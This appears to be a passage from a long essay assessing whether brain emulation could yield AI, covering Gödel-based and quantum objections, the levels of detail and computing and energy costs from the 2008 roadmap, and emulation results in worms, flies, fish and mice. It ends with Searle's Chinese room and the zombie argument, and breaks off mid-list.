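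Aaronson also asks why M should be infallible when no human mathematician is. An accurate emulation of a mathematician would make the mathematician's mistakes, so the argument would not apply to it. The trick also works on people. Penrose cannot affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, though other people and computer programs can easily affirm it. Lucas and Penrose therefore need to assume, in addition to the theorem, that mathematicians can reliably see certain truths that no machine can reach. Aaronson thinks this supposed ability is as hard to test as the claim that a robot could never really enjoy strawberries.

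Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, also holds that human minds exceed the Turing level, the limit of what an ordinary computer can calculate. Rapaport (2022) replies in *Will AI Succeed?*, the draft of his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some aspect of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's proof about the halting problem has.

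A mathematical argument would not be enough by itself, however. Mathematicians can prove that no computer solves a certain problem, but showing that people do solve it requires evidence about people. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, provides a rough test. A program that checks the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception will stop only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could therefore settle the conjecture by working out whether this program ever stops. Mathematicians have been trying to settle it since the eighteenth century. Their failure does not prove that human minds are computable, but it gives no sign that people can solve the halting problem in general.

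### Penrose's physics

Penrose also suggests that the brain might get such a power from the collapse of quantum states, which he thinks is a real physical process connected with gravity that no computer can simulate. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, tiny structural fibres inside cells, make neurons sensitive to this process. Unlike the argument from Gödel's theorem, this is a conjecture in physics and biology, so experiments can count against it.

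Each part of the conjecture could be true without the next. Penrose has argued that experiments might detect or rule out his collapse process in the foreseeable future. Aaronson is deeply sceptical of existing theories of this kind. Even detecting the process would not show that it was uncomputable. An earlier collapse theory, by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, uses random collapses that a computer could imitate. The best support for uncomputability that Aaronson finds in Penrose's work combines a theorem by the mathematician Markov with a speculation by the physicists Geroch and Hartle. Markov proved that no program can always tell whether two four-dimensional shapes have the same basic structure, and Geroch and Hartle speculated that this might matter in quantum gravity.

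The biological evidence weighs against Penrose's proposal. Calculations suggest that delicate quantum states break down in the warm, wet brain far too quickly to play a part in thinking. Microtubules are also common in other kinds of cells, and there is no clear evidence that they are especially sensitive to quantum gravity. More familiar quantum effects would not support his argument, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take an impractically long time.

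Chalmers answers Penrose that engineers might build artificial systems using the same quantum processes, because AI need not run on a classical computer, or on any computer at all. He replies similarly to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Engineers can build systems that don't work that way, such as connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units joined together.

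Chalmers's reply requires a much smaller concession in Dreyfus's case than in Penrose's. Connectionist networks run on ordinary computers, so a brain that works as they do presents no obstacle to computer simulation. If Penrose is right, engineers would need a new kind of device, based on a process that nobody has yet detected. In that case, Chalmers can still conclude that AI is possible, but he has to give up the claim that an ordinary computer running a model could reproduce the brain's behaviour.

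### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues raise a different objection. They say they have proved that creating systems with humanlike or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their theorem is about how hard it would be to find the right program by learning from examples of human behaviour. They do not base it on the view that minds are uncomputable, and they think it useful for cognitive scientists to treat cognition as a form of computation.

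In their problem, AI-by-Learning, an engineer can draw samples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that does somewhat better than chance:

probability of a humanlike response ≥ (number of humanlike responses / number of possible responses) + ε.

If 20 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are humanlike, random guessing succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the program has to beat this by a small margin, ε. The engineer also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

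Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is too hard, by relating it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to determine which. Computer scientists have shown that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could apply it to the labelled strings and see whether the resulting program beat chance. So no such method exists if, as most computer scientists assume, NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

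Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof switches between two kinds of data. The informal version is about situations and human responses, but the formal proof is about a method that learns from any data a computer could generate efficiently, including data nobody could learn from, such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on those codes. Neerlandistiek's (2024) report on a talk by van Rooij includes the qualification that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", whereas engineers who build learning systems routinely make such assumptions.

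Guerzhoy observes that the same proof would show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, although programs have done so. In Guerzhoy's simpler example, the proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below a fixed value, which is easy for images of any size. A defender might object to the ImageNet example because theorems about hardness describe how the work grows as the inputs get longer, so success with one collection proves little. The brightness example avoids this objection because it covers images of every size.

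Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define humanlike behaviour precisely and show that it includes the hard cases. People's ability to carry out complicated procedures might supply such cases. For example, a person with a secret list of random numbers can encode messages so that nobody without the list can predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict this would be uninteresting, because the learner never sees the list. The objection to the proof seems decisive as it stands.

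Even a repaired proof would barely weaken premise (ii), because emulation does not rely on guessing a program from behaviour alone. Predicting the output of a good secret code from examples may be hopeless, but anyone who has the program and the key can copy and run them. Researchers would likewise scan a brain to get at its mechanism directly. They would still have to learn from measurements how neurons respond, but they could study a few neurons at a time.

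### Whether a brain can be copied

Running a copy of a brain requires getting the necessary information out of the original, and Aaronson thinks physics might prevent this. In his talk *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, he recalls being fascinated as a child by a fax machine, until he realised that it sent copyable information and not the paper itself. Quantum information is more like the paper, because the no-cloning theorem states that no device can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. Measuring the original does not help, because a measurement reveals only part of the state and generally disturbs the rest.

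The proof is short. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a mixture α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that determine the chances of measuring 0 or 1. Suppose that a device turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics requires it to act on each part of a mixture separately, so it produces

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two independent copies of the mixture would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

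These match only if α or β is zero, in which case there was no mixture to copy.

Whether this matters for brains depends on whether they have what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". The layer would be a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought and work like an ordinary digital computation. Quantum events could affect these features only as random noise with known probabilities. If brains have such a layer, a scanner could copy it and a computer could supply equivalent noise. Without one, a scan might miss something that affects what the person does, and the no-cloning theorem might make the omission impossible to repair.

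Aaronson describes one way a computer could be unable to simulate a physical brain. Tiny quantum differences might affect whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opens, and chaos might amplify the effect until it changes a decision. The uncertainty would have to be a kind that people cannot reduce to agreed probabilities, because a computer can imitate ordinary quantum randomness. Almost everyone would give even odds that the last digit of a stock index will be even three weeks from now, but there are no agreed odds on whether humans will contact aliens within 500 years. Aaronson suggests that some quantum states left over from the early universe might have this second kind of uncertainty, and calls them freebits.

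He is sceptical of this picture himself, but he gives three conditions it must meet, and failing any of them would count against it. First, the quantum event must affect the decision reasonably soon. Ten seconds would be fine, but a year would make the connection absurd. Second, the event must not have other large effects that an observer could measure and use to predict the decision. Third, the quantum state must not have an earlier cause that somebody could have measured without disturbing the state. For example, if a strange pattern in some light comes from a laser in the next room, an observer could have examined the laser. Neuroscientists can investigate the timing, but tracing the states back to their origins is a task for physics and cosmology.

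The no-cloning theorem does not by itself settle whether a brain can be simulated. The programmer Gidney (2016) argues that even if a person's identity consisted of quantum information, that information would have to interact with other things to affect behaviour, and the interactions might eventually reveal enough to make a copy. A steady supply of new unknown quantum states from outside could prevent copying.

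If Aaronson's freebits exist, nobody could make a copy of a particular person that gave the right probabilities for everything that person might do. But he sees no reason why people could not build a digital "mockup" that fooled the person's closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades. Its choices might eventually diverge badly from the original's, but it would still behave like a human being, which is all the emulation argument requires.

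## How much detail a copy needs, and what brain models have shown

Anyone who builds a model of a brain has to leave out most of its physics. Whether the model still works depends on scale separation. To put the idea exactly, let x be the full physical state of a brain, and f the rule that takes it to its next state. Let c(x) be a coarser description, such as a list of which neurons are firing. The coarse level is good enough if some rule F, which uses only that list, gives

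c(f(x)) ≈ F(c(x)).

To find the left side, let the brain run and then summarise the result. To find the right side, summarise the brain first and then run the model. If the two agree to within the brain's own noise, the builders can ignore everything that c leaves out. (A full version would also include input from the senses.)

Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a computer. The currents in its circuits vary, but a program that emulates it only has to track bits. Physicists can likewise predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without tracking its atoms. Turbulent fluids are harder to simplify, because eddies of many sizes affect one another and no eddy size is a natural cut-off. But engineers can still leave out the molecules and simulate turbulence with equations for a continuous fluid.

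Nobody knows how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Experimenters have influenced sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so a model of only the average activity of large groups of neurons might miss something important. Those experiments don't show whether a model also needs to include the molecules inside each neuron.

Scale separation is the step behind the reproduction claim that experiments can test most directly. It is harder to test whether known physics governs a working brain, because any deviations may be tiny, or whether a copy has a mind, because people disagree about what would show that. To test scale separation, researchers choose a level of detail, build a model at that level and compare it with an animal, which can be as simple as a worm. If the model doesn't match the animal, that counts against the level they chose.

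### The assumptions and levels of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind brain emulation and sort them by kind. They call only physicalism and multiple realizability philosophical. The others concern computing or neuroscience:

- **Computability:** a computer can calculate what the brain does, or else the parts it cannot calculate make no difference to behaviour.
- **Non-organicism:** the builders need to understand the brain's parts and their interactions, but not the whole.
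- **Scale separation:** somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, there is a level of detail that is enough.
- **Component tractability:** people can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them.
- **Simulation tractability:** a computer that people could really build can run the model.
- **Brain-centredness:** the model needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it.

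They expect attempts at emulation to test many of these assumptions. If computability were false, for example, a model built from accurate data should show major discrepancies. They also think enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability, though this depends on whether the right behaviour is good evidence of a mind. Their approach follows Nick Szabo's proposal that anyone promoting an unbuilt technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

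The roadmap also distinguishes eleven levels of detail, numbered from coarsest to finest. Levels 1 and 2 represent the brain as functional modules or connected regions, and level 11 includes quantum interactions. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time at the levels in between.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
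|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons and the state of their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
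| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes within cells | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

At level 6, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. If each takes 1,000 operations to update and the model updates 10,000 times a second, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second. These are rough guesses. The entries for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the stated total.

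Finer levels of detail require steeply more computing power, but builders need to understand less about how the brain works. The mechanics of molecules is well understood, while what a whole brain region does may be extremely complicated. Early emulations might therefore need more detail than later ones, because the first builders will not know what they can safely leave out.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the scale, thought that capturing an individual brain needed at least level 4 and that a full account of its computation probably needed level 6 or finer. These differences matter because level 6 takes ten million times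 as many operations as level 4.

### Evolution and convenient levels

Computers have a convenient level because engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. Euan McLean argues in *Is the mind a program?* that there was no reason for brains to evolve such a level, since a brain only ever has to run one mind and the separation uses extra energy. He adds that natural selection, like a hurried programmer, inserts new features wherever they happen to work, so that after many changes every part depends on every other.

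McLean thinks a usable level of detail has to be simple enough to run on a computer on Earth, contain everything that determines conscious experience, and allow a model to predict its own future without finer details. He thinks the firing of neurons is simple enough but can't be predicted without finer details. One of his examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, cells that can influence how neurons fire. Outside cells, it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes animals sleepy. A model that tracked only the average amount of ATP might therefore get the firing wrong, and where ATP goes depends on further chemistry.

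Several readers replied that perfect prediction is too strict a test. One pointed out that a wiring fault in his laptop affected what it did, although no abstract description of a laptop would include the fault. McLean agreed that this is a matter of degree. Another reader said that omitting a mechanism would matter only if it played a major part in the brain's computation, not if it just affected some firing. McLean answered that there are so many candidate mechanisms that at least one probably plays such a part.

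That answer is good evidence against a model that includes only firing, but it does not show that the right model would be unmanageable. Suppose there are 20 extra mechanisms and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mattering. The chance that at least one matters is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, but the expected number that matter is only two, and the builders might be able to add two. McLean replies that each addition brings in the chemistry that controls it, and then whatever controls that chemistry. The builders can stop where the remaining influences are too small to stand out from the brain's noise, but nobody has yet established where that is.

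The physicist Richard Jones has also argued that brains have no clean "digital abstraction layer", the feature Aaronson thought would make copying possible. Hanson quotes and answers him in *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" is Hanson's word for brain emulations). Jones says that processing information physically remodels the brain, that changes in the shape of molecules underlie this, and that the molecule is therefore the basic unit of biological information processing. He adds that these processes are random.

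Hanson replies that people could say the same of bones, lungs and muscles, yet engineers have replaced the functions of many organs without copying their molecules. Some computer chips can also be rewired by the information they process, and randomness is easy to imitate. Evolution does use modules, or there would be no organs. He also argues that any system that processes signals must shield them from the rest of its physics, or its outputs would not depend reliably on its inputs. An emulation would need to reproduce only the signals and how each part transforms them. He cites the 200,000 people who had artificial ears when he wrote.

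Artificial ears are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. They send a simplified signal to a living brain, which learns to interpret it. This shows that the brain tolerates crude input, but not that engineers could replace the part that learns. His point about shielding is stronger, because a neuron that responded to every small change in its chemistry would be useless for sending messages.

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), argues that brains could not have evolved much shielding because it would have taken too many resources. She calls a system practically medium independent if people can use realistic resources to implement, in a fundamentally different material, a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do. She thinks present neural network models can be implemented with realistic resources but don't account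 for everything the brain is known to do, because they leave out its chemistry. A description of every molecular signal might account for everything, but running it would take more resources than anyone has.

Chirimuuta's argument is about efficiency. An arm used to send signals carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count. It can carry far more if its angle counts too, but the code then works only with something that bends like an arm. In general, a system gets the most out of its material by using as many of that material's particular properties as it can, which makes the code hard to move to another material. Because neurons use a lot of energy and energy was scarce, she concludes that evolution must have used the chemistry already in cells instead of spending energy to make it irrelevant. She thinks this explains how brains run on about 17 watts.

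The arm also shows the limit of Chirimuuta's argument. If an observer can distinguish 180 angles, the arm carries log₂ 180, or about 7.5 bits. Recording the angle to the nearest degree captures the whole message, because noise hides finer differences. Chirimuuta accepts that evolution had to manage noise. Brains may use their chemistry thoroughly and still have a level below which further detail makes no difference.

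So general reasoning about evolution supports both sides, since the need for reliable signals favours shielding and the need to save energy favours using everything. Ordinary experience suggests some shielding, because body temperature changes over a day, altering the speed of chemical reactions throughout the brain, and people remain recognisably themselves. But this only shows that the brain tolerates changes that affect all of it at once. A model could still go wrong by leaving out how the concentration of some chemical varies from place to place in the brain.

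### A missing level and an expensive one

Critics of emulation could be claiming that a copy needs the complete physics, or only that simulating the right level of detail takes too many resources. McLean and Chirimuuta both argue for the second claim. McLean's argument concerns a computer that would fit on Earth, and Chirimuuta defines feasibility by the resources people can reasonably expect to have. She also says that how far a model can depart from the actual molecules is still an open question in neuroscience.

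Jones's claim that the molecule is the basic unit could mean that a model has to follow each molecule, which is level 10, or that it only has to track concentrations in small compartments, which is level 6 or 7. Molecules matter at all of these levels, but level 10 takes 10¹⁸ times as many operations as level 6. Sandberg and Bostrom think concentrations are a plausible place for scale separation, because a compartment with many molecules of the same kind often behaves much like its average.

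Chirimuuta suggests that somebody should work out whether simulating the brain's chemistry would exceed only today's energy supplies or would need resources on a cosmic scale. The 2008 figures allow a rough attempt. Suppose a computer performs 10¹² operations for each joule of energy, a round figure of the order that current AI chips reach at low precision. Running a human brain in real time would then take:

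- about 1 megawatt at level 4
- about 10 gigawatts at level 5, the output of roughly ten large power stations
- about 10 terawatts at level 6, around half the rate at which humanity now uses energy
- about 10³¹ watts at level 10, more than 20,000 times the output of the sun

If level 4 is enough, energy is not a serious obstacle. Level 6 would take too much energy today, but chips a thousand times more efficient would reduce the requirement to what level 5 needs now. Better algorithms might reduce it as well. No foreseeable improvement would make level 10 feasible, so it would make no practical difference whether no level of detail was enough or the right level just took too much energy. Most of the serious disagreement is about levels 4 to 7, where the energy required ranges from manageable to absurdly large.

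High costs threaten Chalmers's premise that people will have the capacity to emulate the brain before long, but not the reproduction claim itself.

### The worm

Researchers can best look for the right level of detail in an animal small enough to model at most levels. One such animal is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes what people have learned from it. The first map of its wiring dates from 1986 and contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that another detects, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. That map combines parts of several worms, and researchers have since mapped about ten more worms.

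In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured how well such maps predict signalling. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses of the others by imaging the calcium that enters cells when they are active. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. Many of the fast effects depended on the kind of packet that releases neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that had been thought to act slowly.

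This experiment is strong evidence that the wiring diagram is not enough in the worm. It does not count against neuron-level models in general, because builders could add the missing signals as a second network. Other researchers have identified 461 matching pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no existing simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

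Some evidence also suggests that a copy doesn't need every detail. Worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, yet they all crawl, feed and search for food in much the same way. The behaviour typical of the species therefore can't depend on the exact set of synapses, though an individual worm's habits might.

Existing models of the whole worm are much less informative than Randi's experiment. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines simulated neurons with a simulated body. It can reproduce basic crawling, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body without getting any feedback from it. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, sends information in both directions between neurons and body. It represents 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and has a body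 with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves towards chemicals in a realistic zigzag.

The team compared only five of BAAIWorm's neuron models with electrical recordings from real cells. They also adjusted the strengths of its connections until its overall activity resembled that of living worms, so the match is partly built in, and many other settings might have matched as well. When they removed the simulated neurons' branches or connections, the model could no longer move forward properly. This shows that the model relies on them, but not that it does so in the way a worm does.

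Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings of neural activity from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict the next moment of activity from the previous ones. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. At the rate that accuracy improved with more data, extending that time ninefold would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks contain no model of the worm's cells, so their results show how predictable the activity is but provide little evidence about which biological details matter.

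### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is the most encouraging case so far. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published a model of almost the entire adult brain, with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The wiring map determines which neurons connect to each other and how strongly, and each cell's probable neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The 2025 report, which Philip Shiu co-wrote, calls the results encouraging.

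The model had only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse, which was the same everywhere in the brain. The team used one known behaviour to set it, so that when sugar-sensing neurons in the model fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then tested the model's predictions about feeding and antennal grooming against calcium imaging and experiments in which researchers switched particular neurons on or off in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

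The model had only one adjustable number, so the team could not have forced it to fit so many results. It made correct predictions even though it left out neuropeptides and gap junctions, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. This is good evidence that a very coarse model is enough to answer some questions, such as which neurons carry a signal from the taste organs to the muscles.

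The 91 percent figure is hard to judge without a comparison. If switching off a neuron had no effect in 80 percent of a set of tests, a model that always predicted "no effect" would score 80 percent. The tests also covered two well-studied circuits, and many checked only whether there would be a response, not its exact timing or strength. A model could pass all of them and still be unable to learn, sleep or choose between food and a mate.

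Wiring predicts much more in the fly than in the worm, even though the worm has only a few hundred neurons. Differences between the animals may explain some of this, since few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire the way most animals' neurons do, and the worm relies heavily on chemicals outside its synapses. But the experiments also tested different things. Randi's team tested thousands of pairs of neurons without selecting those in a known circuit, whereas Shiu's team followed strong pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. Applying the worm test to the fly would show how much of the contrast is due to the animals. Pospisil and colleagues have proposed measuring how the fly's neurons affect one another, but to save time they would assume that unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, an assumption that failed in the worm.

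Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system, about 45,000 neurons. They took the wiring from brain maps and set the remaining values by training the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. The simulated neurons developed several known properties of real ones, such as responding most to movement in a particular direction. When the team altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the model performed much worse. So the wiring and the task together determined much about individual cells that nobody had measured for the model.

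Lifelike movement is much weaker evidence. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly body that walks, flies and makes rapid turns. The artificial neural network that controls it was trained by trial and error and by imitating real flies, not copied from a fly's brain. A convincing video of a simulated animal therefore can't by itself show whether the movements come from the animal's own wiring or from a controller trained to produce them.

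### Fish and mice

Young zebrafish have transparent bodies and about 100,000 neurons, so researchers can watch most of the brain. One public data set, ZAPBench, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, taken about once a second for two hours during nine kinds of visual test. Immer and colleagues trained a network on eight of these tests to predict the next frames of brain activity. On the ninth, its predictions were better one step ahead than further into the future. Adding data from two other fish did not improve its predictions.

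Like the worm networks, this one used no wiring data, so by itself it tests only whether past activity predicts future activity. It is more useful as a baseline for models that include wiring. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring map of the same fish in about a year. If adding the correct map improves the predictions and adding a scrambled one does not, the wiring provides information that past activity does not. Any remaining error must come from noise, poor measurement or a detail the model leaves out.

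A smaller model of part of a fish's brain supports the same conclusion as the fly results. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the brainstem that keeps the eyes steady, and treated each neuron as a simple sum of its inputs. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. For this function, the pattern of connections seems to matter much more than the chemistry of each cell.

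Mouse research has so far covered only small parts of the brain. The largest detailed wiring map, from 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand. Many of the signals these neurons receive come from outside the cube, so even a perfect model of the cube would need those signals as input. Other experiments have recorded the activity of about a million neurons in mouse cortex at once, roughly one percent of the neurons in the brain.

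There is a hint of scale separation here too. Chirimuuta cites Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), who found that an extremely simplified model of one layer of visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Comparisons like this are the most direct way to find out what a model can omit, because the researchers change only the level of detail. The result applies to how one layer responds to images, and a layer that is learning might need a more detailed model.

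Researchers have also built simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and had no map of a human brain to work from. These simulations test whether computers can handle a network of that size, but do not show that the network behaves like a brain.

### What is missing

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as covering a whole brain if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, which the fly model does. But nobody has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see each cell fire. In zebrafish the best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain, and in the worm about half the neurons, usually too slowly to follow fast signals. Recordings also last only minutes or hours, so they cannot show how a brain changes over months.

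Most wiring maps also lack chemical detail. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about its receptors or the ion channels nearby, which help determine how strongly one cell affects another. Researchers who use only the wiring must guess the strength of each connection. Those who use only recordings of neural activity often find that many different sets of values fit equally well. They could narrow the choice by activating and silencing neurons one at a time, as Randi's team did, and checking which models predict the results.

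The most useful data would combine activity, wiring and chemistry from the same animal, but such data sets are exceptionally rare. Without them, a model built from one animal's wiring can only be checked against the behaviour of others, so nobody can tell whether it reproduces that particular animal. Flies would suit a test of this because even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as preferring to turn left, that last for days. A team could record a fly's preference, map its brain, and ask people who do not know the preference to predict it from a model of that brain.

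The field also has no agreed standard of success. Some teams report errors in predicted brain activity, some report correct predictions about single neurons, and others show a simulated animal that moves convincingly. Because these results cannot be ranked, a new claim to have emulated an animal means little until the researchers say which tests the emulation passed.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Maps will probably continue to outgrow recordings, because researchers can cut up and scan a dead brain at their own pace but have to record a living one while it works. For large brains, modellers would then have to infer how a cell behaves from its structure and chemistry, a method they could develop and check in small animals first.

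### If the worm keeps failing

Decades after the first map of the worm's wiring, nobody has emulated the worm. This is only limited evidence against emulation, because for most of that time researchers could not have run a fair test. They only began to control the worm's neurons with light in 2005, and they still lack electrical measurements for most of its cells. The failure is good evidence, though, that a wiring diagram alone is far from enough to emulate the worm.

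We could learn much more from a future failure. Suppose a well-funded team recorded nearly all of a worm's neurons, mapped the same worm's synapses and gap junctions, and measured its neuropeptides and the electrical properties of its cells. If their model still could not predict how the worm responded to new situations, and other teams confirmed the result, that level of detail would probably not be enough for worms.

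Lack of computing power would not explain a failure to emulate the worm. If demands scale with the number of synapses, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for models that divide neurons into compartments, a worm model needs about 5,000 / 10¹⁵, or 5 × 10⁻¹², of the computing power that a human brain model needs. A level 6 model of the worm would then take about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, which a single modern chip can provide. A level 8 model would take 5 × 10¹⁵, which a small cluster could handle. Researchers could therefore test levels in the worm that would take too much computing power to test in a human brain model. If each of these levels failed, even with good data, we should be much less confident that any practical level of detail is enough.

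Such failures would not show that a brain does something no computer can simulate, because level 10 would remain untested. Simulating even a worm at that level would take about 5 × 10³¹ operations per second. The failures also would not apply directly to people. A worm has so few neurons that it may rely more on the chemistry inside each one, whereas a large brain can use many cells for the same job and average out their differences. If so, neuron-level models might succeed in mammals after failing in worms. But human neurons contain much of the same molecular machinery, and people learn and remember far more than worms do, so models of human brains could need the extra detail at least as much.

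Success with the worm would leave a similar gap. It would show that a certain level of detail was enough for 300 neurons over the period the team tested, perhaps a few hours of crawling and feeding. Even a longer experiment could not show whether the same level is enough for a human brain, which stores memories for decades, because the worm lives for only about two weeks.

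## Whether a working copy would have a mind

Suppose researchers find the right level of detail, and an emulation of a woman called Ruth talks, jokes and makes decisions just as she would. People could still disagree about whether the emulation is intelligent, whether it is conscious and whether it is Ruth. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, warns against conflating such claims. Kent points out that an emulation could include everything relevant to behaviour and still not be conscious, unless functionalism is true. And a conscious emulation of Ruth's brain need not be the same person as Ruth, because nobody really understands what makes someone the same person from one moment to the next.

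### Intelligence by stipulation

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, by which he means a system's physical outputs. This makes premise (iii), that emulating the brain will give us AI, almost true by definition. Some doubt remains because an emulation has to match human behaviour only approximately, so it might hold an ordinary conversation well and still be poor at long chains of reasoning. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so an emulation that took a year to answer each question could still count as intelligent.

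The stipulation leaves out consciousness, understanding and intentionality (the way a thought can be about something, such as Paris). Chalmers accepts this because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. That is a good reason when the subject is the effects of AI, but it doesn't help Ruth if she wants to know whether a copy of her would feel anything.

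### Block's table and Searle's room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. If every remark had 20 sensible replies and a conversation ran to 50 remarks, the machine would have to store about 20⁵⁰, or 10⁶⁵, conversations. Nobody could build it, but it is logically possible, and Block thought it plainly unintelligent even though its conversation would be perfect.

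His example is a good reason to think that "intelligent" ordinarily means more than "behaves intelligently". It does not count against emulations, because Ruth's emulation would work out its answers by modelling what happens in her brain.

John Searle's 1980 objection applies directly to emulations. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, and the rules tell the man which symbols to pass back. The people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the conversation. The man does everything a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also considered a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Here the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each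 synapse, and Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of neural firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

Many people reply that the man is only one part of the system, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. But a man who kept track of more than 100 trillion valves in his head would be running a second process, with its own memories and its own side of the conversation, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that this process lacks understanding.

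Searle's example therefore depends on how hard it is to believe that water pipes could understand anything, but it is not much easier to believe that neurons could. Chalmers admits that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but adds that the same is true of a biological one. Searle gives us a reason not to assume that an emulation would have a mind, but he does not show that it would lack one.

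### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences at all. Chalmers and others use zombies to argue against physicalism:

1. People can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If they can, zombies are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness, so physicalism is false.

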